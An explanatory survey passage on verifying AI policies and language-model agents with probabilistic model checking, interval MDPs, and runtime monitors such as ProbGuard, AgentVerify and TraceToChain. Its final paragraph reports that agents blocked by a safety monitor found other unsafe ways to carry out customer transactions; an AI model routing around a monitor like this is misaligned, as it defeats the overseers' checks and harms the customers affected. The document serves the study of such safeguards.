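Changing the prompt's wording creates a new policy, which needs its own check. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) found that in text generation, replacing a word with a synonym can significantly change a model's behavior.

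A single check could cover several wordings if it allowed every action that any of them produces. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) describes policies that permit several actions in a state and uses model checking to find their best and worst cases. In the worked example, if one wording led to "left" in cell 2 and another led to "down", the risk would lie between zero and one half.

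Fixing the seed may not make a model's answers repeatable when it runs on a cloud service. Gross notes that such services can give different answers to the same prompt even when the model always picks the most likely token. An engineer could store the answers from the check in a table and use the table as the policy. The proof would then apply to the policy that runs, and the language model would no longer be needed. Networks with weights written by a language model have the same advantage, because they do not change after the check.

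A program can also check a model that picks its tokens at random, if the token probabilities are available. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) build a Markov chain whose states are partial texts, and cut off unlikely or overly long continuations. If the remaining texts that satisfy the property have total probability p, and the cut-off continuations have total probability r, then the true probability of satisfying the property lies between p and p + r.

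One test of this used a small model that plans manufacturing steps. A version of the model produced the correct plan for every test case when it always picked the most likely token. But more than 9% of its probability was on sequences it could produce only by sampling tokens at random. Checking a policy only on its most likely tokens can therefore miss much of what the same model does when it samples.

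### Bounding probabilities over regions

No program can list all the states if they contain real numbers, such as a car's distance and speed. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) divides the states into regions instead. In its model, the environment is deterministic and the policy chooses its actions at random. As in the original Decima, a softmax converts the network's scores into probabilities, which can differ between points in the same region.

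For each action, an MILP solver finds bounds on the score over the whole region. The action's highest score and the other actions' lowest scores give an upper bound on its probability, while its lowest score and the others' highest scores give a lower bound. This produces an interval MDP, whose transitions have ranges of probabilities instead of single values. The model checker uses the least favorable values in these ranges, so its result is an upper bound on the true probability of failure within a given number of steps.

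The upper bound can be much higher than the true value. Suppose a policy makes three decisions, and the probability of a fatal action at each one lies between 0.01 and 0.1. The upper bound is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, even if the true probability is only 0.03.

Bacci and Parker reduce this error by splitting regions until the ranges are narrow enough. The shape of the regions also affects the error. For a policy that keeps a ball bouncing for 20 steps, one analysis with rectangular regions gave an upper bound of 0.63. With octagons the bound was 0, which proves that the policy is safe in the model. For a cruise controller over seven steps, the bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the shapes and how finely the program split them. The tightest bound took 152 minutes to compute, and the loosest took 29. By contrast, the 0.96 for Gemma on the lake is the actual probability in the model.

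### Agents with memory and tools

Many language model agents keep a record of earlier steps and include it in the next prompt. Like the hidden state of a recurrent network, this record becomes part of the state, so different histories no longer lead to the same state. The check must again enumerate traces, and their number grows exponentially with the number of decisions. On the slippery lake, with three possible moves per step, an agent that remembers its whole path may need up to 29,524 prompts for ten decisions, which would take about eight hours at one second per prompt. Fifteen decisions could need more than seven million prompts, which would take 83 days.

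One way around this is to leave the language model out of the proof. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes AgentVerify as modelling the software around the agent, including memory, tool calls and the points where a human has to approve an action, as a finite-state machine in which the language model can give any answer at each point. A proof then holds whatever the language model does, but a reported violation may depend on an answer the model would never give, much like a spurious trace from the scheduler's incomplete encoding.

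Other tools estimate a Markov chain from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each moment by a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination follows another. In its household example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, which gives a probability of about 17%. While the agent runs, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. In tests with household agents, prompting them again at these moments reduced unsafe behavior by 65%, and the agents still completed 80% as many tasks as before.

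The guarantee for such a chain is statistical, and it assumes that the chosen conditions contain everything that matters for the next step. TraceToChain, a tool from *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), tests this assumption by checking whether a model that also uses the previous state fits the recorded runs better. On seven controlled sets of runs, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps differed from the observed one by at most 0.053. The tool has not been tested yet on the original runs from standard software engineering and customer service benchmarks.

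*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, none of which demonstrates model checking on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions. Monitoring during operation is more mature, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one of the studies, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carried out transactions for customers. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.
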